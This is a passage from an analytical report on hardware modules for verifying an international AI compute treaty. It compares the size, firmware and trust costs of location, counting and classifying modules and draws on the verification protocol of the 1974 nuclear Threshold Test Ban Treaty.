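Delay is the only one of these measures that loses no detail. It suits secrets that expire, such as the date a company will finish training its next model. It doesn't protect model weights that remain valuable for years, so chip-level recordings would still be too sensitive to release.

The prover can store the readings itself during the delay, as long as the sensor sends the verifier a signed hash-chain head every day. Whether the verifier can still intervene depends on the length of the delay. With a 30-day delay, the first evidence of the 116-day run would arrive when the run was about a quarter complete. With a 180-day delay, it would arrive two months after the run ended.

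## Three module specifications compared

Each function described so far has its own cost, but a complete module costs less than their sum because several functions can use the same circuits. Three specifications cover most of what a treaty might require:

- The location module proves that a registered chip is present and roughly where the prover declared it.
- The counting module also keeps a log head, a monotonic counter and an operation total, which the compute cap needs.
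- The classifying module also checks what kind of work the chip is doing, and it accepts firmware updates.

### The location and counting modules

Assume that both modules last ten years, run no software and sign with the hash-based scheme. The location module reports once a month and the counting module once a day. The two states create the key together and the verifier's equipment does the timing, so neither module needs a random number generator or a trusted clock.

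| Circuit | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash circuit | 10 kGE | Assumed for a slow, compact 256-bit hash; 8 to 15 is plausible |
| Control of signing and antifuses | 5 kGE | Assumed; 3 to 10 is plausible |
| Location reply | 2 kGE | 256 one-bit registers and some control logic |
| Serial port | 22 kGE | Size in Earl Grey; a minimal port might need 2 |
| Location module | 39 kGE | Sum of the rows above |
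| Log control | 3 kGE | Assumed; 2 to 5 is plausible |
| Counters and job label | 24 kGE | Clock cycles, five number formats and sparse instructions on 500 matrix units |
| Counting module | 66 kGE | Location module plus the two rows above |

More than half of the location module is a port that never handles the key. The choice of signature affects the module's size less. *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices* (Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber, 2010) compares four designs for a 192-bit curve, which range from 11.7 to 24.8 kGE. Replacing the hash circuit and its control with one of these designs would give a location module of 36 to 49 kGE. A module that only had to identify itself might be slightly smaller, since Batina, Guajardo and colleagues (2006) estimated 8,500 to 14,000 gates for secure identification of a radio tag.

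The location module needs about 2,500 bits of memory: a 256-bit seed, a 64-bit identity number, 128 antifuses and 2,048 bits of working memory. The working memory can be this small because the prover's computer stores the public hash tree and attaches the hashes that link each signature to the public key.

The counting module needs about 12,000 bits of memory. It has 4,096 antifuses, enough for ten years of daily reports and more than 400 restarts. It also stores the log head and counter, with a permanent copy of both, and the last ten log entries. At six transistors per bit of SRAM and an assumed two per bit of permanent memory, the location module has about 170,000 transistors in total and the counting module about 300,000.

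### Counting shared circuits once

Separate devices for location, logging and counting would each need its own hash circuit, signing control and port. The devices would take up 39, 40 and 61 kGE, or 140 kGE in total, compared with 66 kGE for the counting module. Adding up published figures for separate functions can therefore overstate the size of a module by a factor of two.

Wenger and colleagues measured a similar saving. Their ECDSA signer takes 11,686 gate equivalents, and adding signature verification raises this to only 13,620 because both programs run on the same processor. Using the signer alongside a separate chip that can both sign and verify would take 25,306.

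Because the log shares the module's hash circuit, removing the log would save less than 5 percent of the counting module's logic, but the verifier would lose every hourly record. With ECDSA, the log would need more logic, because the module would still need a modern hash circuit for it.

A shared circuit can do only one job at a time, so an hourly log entry may have to wait briefly while the circuit computes a signature. A signature takes roughly 570 hashes, or about 0.6 seconds at 1 MHz if each hash takes 1,000 cycles. The parties also have to check that the circuit erases everything derived from the seed before it hashes a log entry.

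### Where the size jumps

A programmable processor can be small, but making its program memory writable adds many transistors. The 11,686 gate equivalents in Wenger and colleagues' signer include a 16-bit processor, its working memory and its program. The program's 1,662 steps are stored in a fixed table of about 16,000 transistors. Storing them in SRAM, so that the program could be changed, would take about 160,000 transistors if each step fitted in a 16-bit instruction.

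Updates also need room for a second copy of the firmware. The OpenTitan layout in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* has two 32 KB banks for this purpose. Adding a SERV processor, 64 KB of SRAM and two 64 KB permanent copies of the firmware to the counting module would bring it to about 5.6 million transistors, 19 times its original size. The larger module might be able to run a simple classifier that separates training from inference using power and similar readings.

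A classifying module that follows the full flexHEG design, with a record of every operation, has about 1.27 billion transistors, more than 4,000 times as many as the counting module. That total includes the processor, the table of operation counts, and the same memory as OpenTitan, 128 KB of working memory and 2 MB of flash. Petrie and Aarne also consider a table for a million sources, which takes 30 MB and would raise the total to about 2.6 billion.

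The specification also calls for the processor to keep months of records. At an estimated 10 KB a second, three months of records would take 78 GB per chip. Most of this can be stored outside the trusted base, because the specification allows partly untrusted storage as long as a small secure memory can reveal any changes.

### Firmware and its bugs

The best evidence on firmware comes from *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust code for security bugs. Caliptra's core firmware has 37,000 lines. A classifying module would need a similar amount of code, plus parsers and rules that Petrie and Aarne expect to take 28 to 34 person-years. If each person-year produces 2,000 to 5,000 lines, the total would be 93,000 to 207,000 lines.

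MacDonald and colleagues used an AI model to scan five sets of firmware and hardware code, totaling 59,700 lines, once each. They found 27 previously unknown bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed as relevant to security, or about one per 2,200 lines. At that rate, the classifying module would have 40 to 90 such bugs. The true rate could be much higher, because the same model found only 10 of 34 known bugs in a separate test. However, the 27 include missing precautions that matter only if an attacker has another way in.

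The counting module has no firmware, but its circuitry is also designed in code. If that code is 5,000 lines long, slightly longer than VRASED's hardware code, the same bug rate implies about two bugs. They would be in all two million modules, and no update could fix them. The parties should therefore formally verify the design before manufacture, which is realistic for code of this size.

Updates could fix the classifying module's firmware, but both states would have to review each version, and even colleagues can disagree about what they find. When more than one Caliptra maintainer reviewed the same finding, they agreed on whether it was a security bug only 51 percent of the time, largely because one maintainer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit it directly.

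A presence check might need no new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only software updates that use security features already on the chip. The parties would then have to trust all the firmware behind those features, which for Caliptra is 37,000 lines.

### The three budgets

| | Location module | Counting module | Classifying module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 39 kGE | 66 kGE | About 275,000 kGE |
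| Memory | 2,500 bits | 12,000 bits | About 40 million bits |
| Firmware | None | None | 93,000 to 207,000 lines |
| Hardware code (assumed) | 3,000 lines | 5,000 lines | Not estimated |
| Keys | One secret seed | One secret seed | A secret seed, session keys for encrypted links, and the public keys of everyone who approves updates |
| Interfaces | One serial link | Serial link, signals from the matrix units and an input for job labels | Server connection, network in both directions and access to the chip's memory |

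A break-in is more serious in Petrie and Aarne's design because each module holds a session key for every chip that sends it data. An attacker who extracted these keys could read or forge those chips' messages, whereas breaking into a counting module would endanger only that module's own reports.

The work outside the module also grows with each specification:

| Module | Prover | Verifier | Inspectors |
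|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Stores the hash tree and forwards messages | Sends nonces, times replies and checks signatures | Watch the creation of keys, check that modules are attached and send samples to a laboratory |
| Counting | Also stores the log and the ledger of jobs | Also adds up totals, weights number formats and picks jobs to re-run | Also secure the cluster for re-runs |
| Classifying | Also declares each operation and installs updates | Also reviews and approves firmware | Also check enclosures and supervise repairs |

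### What each module catches and misses

The location module can detect a prover moving 100,000 chips to a secret site 2,000 km away, because the replies arrive too late or not at all, but it can't detect a forbidden training run inside a declared building. A power meter for the whole site could detect that run if the prover had declared only inference there. The equipment is simple, but with a false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute recording, the detector would produce about three false alarms a day at each site.

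The counting module catches a prover that exaggerates how long its permitted work took, because the extra operations appear in the totals. It misses a forbidden run that the prover labels as text generation if the declared jobs account for the same number of operations. Re-running a sample of the work would catch this, unless the prover had found a reliable way to fool the test. The re-runs would occupy a cluster of 1,000 chips for 8 to 16 days a year. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, excluding the cost of securing the building.

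The classifying module could detect and stop the mislabelled run while it was still in progress. It would also avoid sending the prover's code and data to a shared cluster. However, Petrie and Aarne's estimates for developing it add up to 42 to 88 person-years before integration, in a project they expect to cost $10 million to $100 million. The parties would also have to inspect more than a billion transistors per sampled module. If the parties can accept finding a violation after the run has finished, the counting module with re-runs is the better choice for the compute cap.

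Modules cannot report on chips that were never fitted with them. Baker and colleagues point out that even if chips were designed to run only permitted work, inspectors would still have to find chip factories and perhaps older computing clusters, probably with the help of satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates registers of chips and data centres as highly feasible within a year. The data-centre register could include sites without AI chips that their owners might later convert. A possible threshold is 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s, which thousands to tens of thousands of data centres would meet.

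At that ratio, a hidden run on 100,000 chips would draw about 100 MW, which is hard to conceal in one building. Suppose the prover instead spread the chips over 100 of its 10,000 registered sites. Inspectors would need 299 random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those sites. If each visit took two people one week, the search would occupy about 13 inspectors for a year. Finding unregistered sites would require a separate search.

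### How far the ranking depends on the assumptions

The sizes of the small modules are uncertain. The location module takes 15 kGE with a minimal port and the lowest figures for the other circuits. It takes about 100 kGE if protection against power measurements triples the size of the circuits that handle the key and the other assumptions are also unfavourable. The counting module ranges from 18 kGE if it counts only clock cycles to about 150 kGE on a chip with 1,000 matrix units. These ranges overlap, but the counting module is always larger under the same assumptions because it contains everything in the location module. Even the simple classifier, at 5.6 million transistors, is more than eight times the size of the largest counting module.

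The ranking can change if the trusted base includes the parts of the AI chip that the parties have to trust. For an operation total, these are the matrix units, schedulers and instruction decoders. If these parts make up more than 1.6 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, the counting module has a larger trusted base than the full classifying module. They almost certainly do, since the chip is designed mainly for matrix arithmetic.

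The classifying module could in principle repeat operations itself instead of trusting those parts, but only if it can read the chip's true memory. Petrie and Aarne also suggest the chip's own performance counters as one source for the operation total, which would mean trusting the chip again.

Counting clock cycles avoids most of this problem. A module that recorded only cycles and job labels would take about 43 kGE, and the parties would need to trust little of the AI chip beyond its clock. But idle capacity would count toward the prover's total.

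The full counting module already includes a cycle counter, so the parties could have the module sign both totals. The verifier would treat the cycle total as an upper limit and the operation total as a claim to test. A sabotaged matrix unit could then hide work only in capacity the prover reported as unused, and a power meter could show whether supposedly idle chips were drawing too much power.

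## Keeping the requirement list short during negotiation

The 66 kGE counting module is still only a design, and negotiators would probably enlarge it before anyone built it. The verifier's analysts would ask for more evidence because they can't know which rules the states will adopt later. Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to check any rule, though he asks his readers whether that is trying to do too much. The prover's security officials would ask for protection against leaks. The agencies running the modules would want diagnostics to tell a broken module from a sabotaged one, and engineers would want a way to install updates.

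Each request sounds reasonable but has a drawback. Suppose every module also reported its temperature once an hour, with four noisy bits in each reading. A malicious module could hide about 4.4 KB of data a year in those bits, enough for more than 130 encryption keys of 256 bits. If the prover insisted on a second set of counters to check the verifier's, the extra counters would add 24 kGE, over a third of the module's logic, and the module would also need a circuit to compare the two sets.

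Adding one function also tends to mean adding others. When trusted platform modules gained a clock in version 2.0, they also gained reset counts, a reliability flag and commands that let the owner alter the time.

### Measuring nuclear tests at close range

American and Soviet negotiators went through a similar process with equipment for measuring nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) limited both countries' underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it entered into force only in December 1990, with a long new protocol on verification.

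In the 1970s, both states intended to rely mainly on seismic waves. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American estimates then had a factor-of-two uncertainty, so 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough, but President Reagan did not and called for new negotiations based on an on-site method, CORRTEX. Inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and inspectors estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. The Reagan administration expected this to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock.

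The basic equipment was a cable and a recorder. But a cable so close to a nuclear device could also carry signals that the host wanted to keep secret, and the 1990 protocol added several layers of protection:

1. The host supplies an anti-intrusiveness device for each cable, which interrupts any signal unrelated to the yield. Both sides must have approved the type of device, but the host alone controls its trigger once everyone has left the area.
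2. Further devices in the verifier's recording building monitor the length of the interruption and the power supply of the anti-intrusiveness device.
3. The host may put up its own instrument building, at least 50 metres from the verifier's, to control and monitor the anti-intrusiveness devices. Optical fibres connect the two buildings.
4. The verifier may add an isolation transformer, which passes a signal on without a direct electrical connection, at the input of each anti-intrusiveness device.
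5. Neither side may touch the protective devices unless the other is watching, and both sides seal the recording building whenever the inspectors are away.

The anti-intrusiveness device protected the host, but the verifier also had to trust it, because a host that triggered it too early could cut off the measurement. The protocol therefore forbids the device from interfering with data the verifier needs, and lets both sides test it until the final rehearsal. A privacy filter in an AI verification module would raise the same problem, since a prover could use it to remove evidence.

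### Delay and duplicate equipment

The equipment also had to pass a review before its first use. The verifier gave at least 30 days' notice before delivering it, and the host then had up to 45 days to approve or reject each part. A rejected part could come back in modified form, but the notice and review started again, so each rejection could add another 75 days.

For each test, the verifier could then send two identical sets of the main equipment at least 45 days before installing the cables. The host chose one set for use and could inspect the other for 30 days without the verifier's staff present. For the cables, the two sides mixed both sets and divided them again at random before the host chose. The host could cut as much as 150 metres of cable from the set it inspected. After the test, it could inspect the equipment for another 30 days.

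This arrangement gave the host strong protection. If the verifier had hidden a transmitter in one of the two sets, the host would have had an even chance of inspecting that set. If a laboratory instead examines one AI module in every thousand, a single leaking module has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being examined. But duplicate sets suit small numbers of devices, because for two million modules the parties would have to build four million and examine half of them. The method is more realistic for the few computers in an evaluation room, and perhaps for 5,000 network taps.

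### Whether the cable was needed

The added equipment may have brought little extra accuracy. Seismic estimates improve when analysts combine several kinds of wave whose errors are independent. If each of $Z$ methods has an uncertainty factor $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}.$$

With $K=2$, van der Vink and Paine get an uncertainty of 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Measuring tests of known yield at the same site would reduce the uncertainty further. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that the on-site method would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements. The original 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only on ratification. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

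Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials favoured the cable partly because it would delay a complete ban on testing. The cable needs preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect secret tests. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group, so neither was neutral, but a former Defense Department official described the same motive in 1988.

Press reports said that in a joint experiment that year, the cable method measured an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic equipment measured 140. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is consistent with a true yield of 125, so the result did not prove a violation. But it left the parties with the kind of ambiguity the cable was meant to reduce.

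The experiments were still useful politically. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024* credits them with leading to ratification, because experts from each country could assess the other's methods. Equipment that adds little accuracy may be worth having if a legislature won't approve a treaty without it. But the protocol gave inspectors the right to measure only tests held at least 200 days after the treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990, so American inspectors never used the equipment on a Soviet test under the treaty.

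### Limits in the same protocol

The negotiators did curb some requests. They allowed no more than six sensing cables in each hole and normally restricted the cable method to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, where a violation was more plausible. A verifier that used the cable method on one of these larger tests had to give up its right to a separate on-site inspection.

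The protocol's rules for seismic measurements were also much simpler. The verifier could bring its own instruments to three existing stations on the host's territory, with at most five people at each, whereas the cable method could take 35 people for a test of standard design. The seismic instruments needed no anti-intrusiveness device, probably because they were far from the bomb. The American stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington State, while the tests took place in Nevada.

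Designers of AI verification equipment can use distance in the same way. A power meter at the edge of a site needs far less protection than a processor that reads a chip's memory. If either could detect the violation, the parties should choose the meter, even if its readings take more work to analyse.

### Should a network tap recognise files?

In Cankaya's design, a network tap hashes groups of packets without identifying which file or answer they belong to. He leaves open whether the tap could also recognise whole files without becoming too easy to attack, and how much the verifier needs to know about the type of data it selects for checking.

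Having the tap recognise files would make the verifier's checks slightly more efficient, but hardly enough to justify changing the trusted hardware. Suppose an answer takes up 70 packets and the tap computes one hash for every 150. If the answer falls across two hashes, the evaluation room has to read 300 packets to check it. If the tap recognised files, it could give the answer its own hash, and the room would read only 70 packets. At 200 bytes per packet, this saves 46 KB.

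The change would require the tap to follow every connection separately, put late packets back in order and parse each file format. Reserving 64 KB for each of 1,000 connections while waiting for late packets would take about 3.1 billion transistors of SRAM, compared with about 2.4 million transistors for the hash circuits on a 400 Gbit/s link. The tap would also need updates for new file formats, and the prover could write files that exploit bugs in the tap's software.

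It would also weaken the prover's privacy, because a short answer with its own hash is easy to guess.

File recognition can move out of the trusted base because the prover's manifest already lists what each hash represents, and checking the packets in the evaluation room would expose a false entry. Cankaya suggests that the prover could keep a detailed manifest private and give the verifier a public version with only broad labels, such as "file download".

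The verifier can't rely on the labels when it chooses what to check. Suppose the prover labels forbidden answers as file downloads, and the hashes of those answers make up 0.1 percent of all hashes. A verifier that checks only hashes labelled as answers will never find them. If it instead draws half of its 3,000 daily samples at random from all the hashes, it has a 78 percent chance each day of drawing at least one. Sampling this way is less efficient but adds nothing to the tap, so the tap should hash bytes and leave file recognition to the evaluation room.

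### A procedure for handling requests

The parties could agree on a procedure before they discuss individual functions:

1. Whoever requests a function names the treaty rule that it serves.
2. They also describe a specific violation that the verifier would miss without it. For a function that protects the prover, they describe a specific leak.
3. Engineers from both sides check whether the function could run outside the module without false results going unnoticed.
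4. The whole module stays below a fixed ceiling, with separate limits for logic, memory, connections and the number of bits in each report.
5. Each addition comes with a removal.
6. Any change after the parties have approved the design goes into a new module, never into an update for an old one.

Separate limits on logic and connections matter because a small circuit, such as OpenTitan's USB port, can do a lot of damage. A limit on connections, like the six-cable rule, would exclude such a port, which a limit on logic alone would allow.

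The table applies the procedure to some likely requests for the counting module.

| Request | What the parties would miss without it | Alternative outside the module | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts for each number format | A run that exceeds the cap once the parties weight the formats | None, because nobody outside has a count that the verifier can trust | Keep |
| Satellite receiver | A move to a nearby secret site | A sealed landmark in the declared building | Leave out |
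| Hourly temperature readings | No violation | Inspectors replace modules that stop reporting | Leave out |
| Second set of counters for the prover | Data hidden in the totals | The prover compares rounded totals with its own records | Leave out |
| Firmware updates | No current violation | A new module | Leave out |

The removal rule makes the parties compare functions. Suppose the ceiling is 70 kGE and the verifier wants to count three more number formats, which would add about 12 kGE and bring the module to 78 kGE. The parties could bring it down to 58 kGE by replacing the 22 kGE serial port with a minimal 2 kGE one. If they couldn't find a saving like this, the verifier would have to decide which existing function mattered less than the new formats.

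Negotiators could defeat this rule by filling the first draft with parts they planned to trade away later, so the parties should apply the first three steps to the original list as well. If the parties discover a method of cheating that the module can't detect within its ceiling, they could raise the ceiling, but only through the process for amending the treaty, so that a technical committee couldn't do it alone.

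The test-ban protocol contains a useful rule for disputed changes. The verifier had to give the host a diagram of its equipment and report any late change at least two days before the final rehearsal. The host then had one day to reject the change, with written reasons. If it did, the verifier went back to the arrangement the host had already approved. A similar rule for AI modules would keep the old design in service during a dispute, so neither state could stop verification by refusing a change. But one day would be far too short to review a chip, and silence should not count as approval.

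### The risk of obsolescence

A module that nobody can update may become obsolete within a few years. AI chips change quickly, new training methods could make the agreed rules irrelevant, and a flaw in the design would affect every module. Cankaya wants a verification system to adapt quickly to rule changes without new hardware. Replacing modules is slow. If a technician needed 15 minutes for each one, replacing two million would take 500,000 hours of work, or about 250 person-years. If the modules were built into the AI chips, the parties would have to wait for new chips.

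However, much of what needs to change can stay outside the module. If the parties lower the cap from $10^{27}$ operations to $10^{26}$, the verifier changes a number on its own computer and the modules keep reporting the same totals. The verifier can also change the weight it gives each number format, or apply a new test to old records. A new number format would need a new counter, but new formats normally arrive with new AI chips, which need modules anyway.

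Outside analysis can use only what the module recorded, which is a reason to record more than today's rules require. The parties can do this with little added logic by using a hash, since one 256-bit hash commits the prover to a record of any length. A separate counter for every category that might matter later would add logic each time. The prover must store the record itself. Recording more doesn't help with a design flaw in the module, which the parties can correct only by replacing the module.

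Seismologists similarly improved their estimates of nuclear yields by changing the analysis. Van der Vink and Paine describe a 1965 American test in Alaska that had a yield of 80 kilotons but appeared to have 300 when analysts used a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the formula overestimated explosions elsewhere. Analysts could correct for this without changing the instruments. Later, estimates based on a different type of wave, measured at a station in Norway, came within 30 percent of the yields of four Soviet tests. Four tests are a small sample, and the comparison was possible only because a Soviet journal had published the yields.

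A verifier that is free to change its analysis can also get it wrong. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame this for the American government's repeated accusations, from 1981 to 1990, that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. A verifier could misread a module's totals in the same way, and the prover would need a way to show the mistake. Under the 1990 protocol, inspectors had to give the host a copy of their data, a description of the recording format, and the program needed to read it. An AI agreement should also require the verifier to share the method behind any accusation, so the prover can repeat the calculation.
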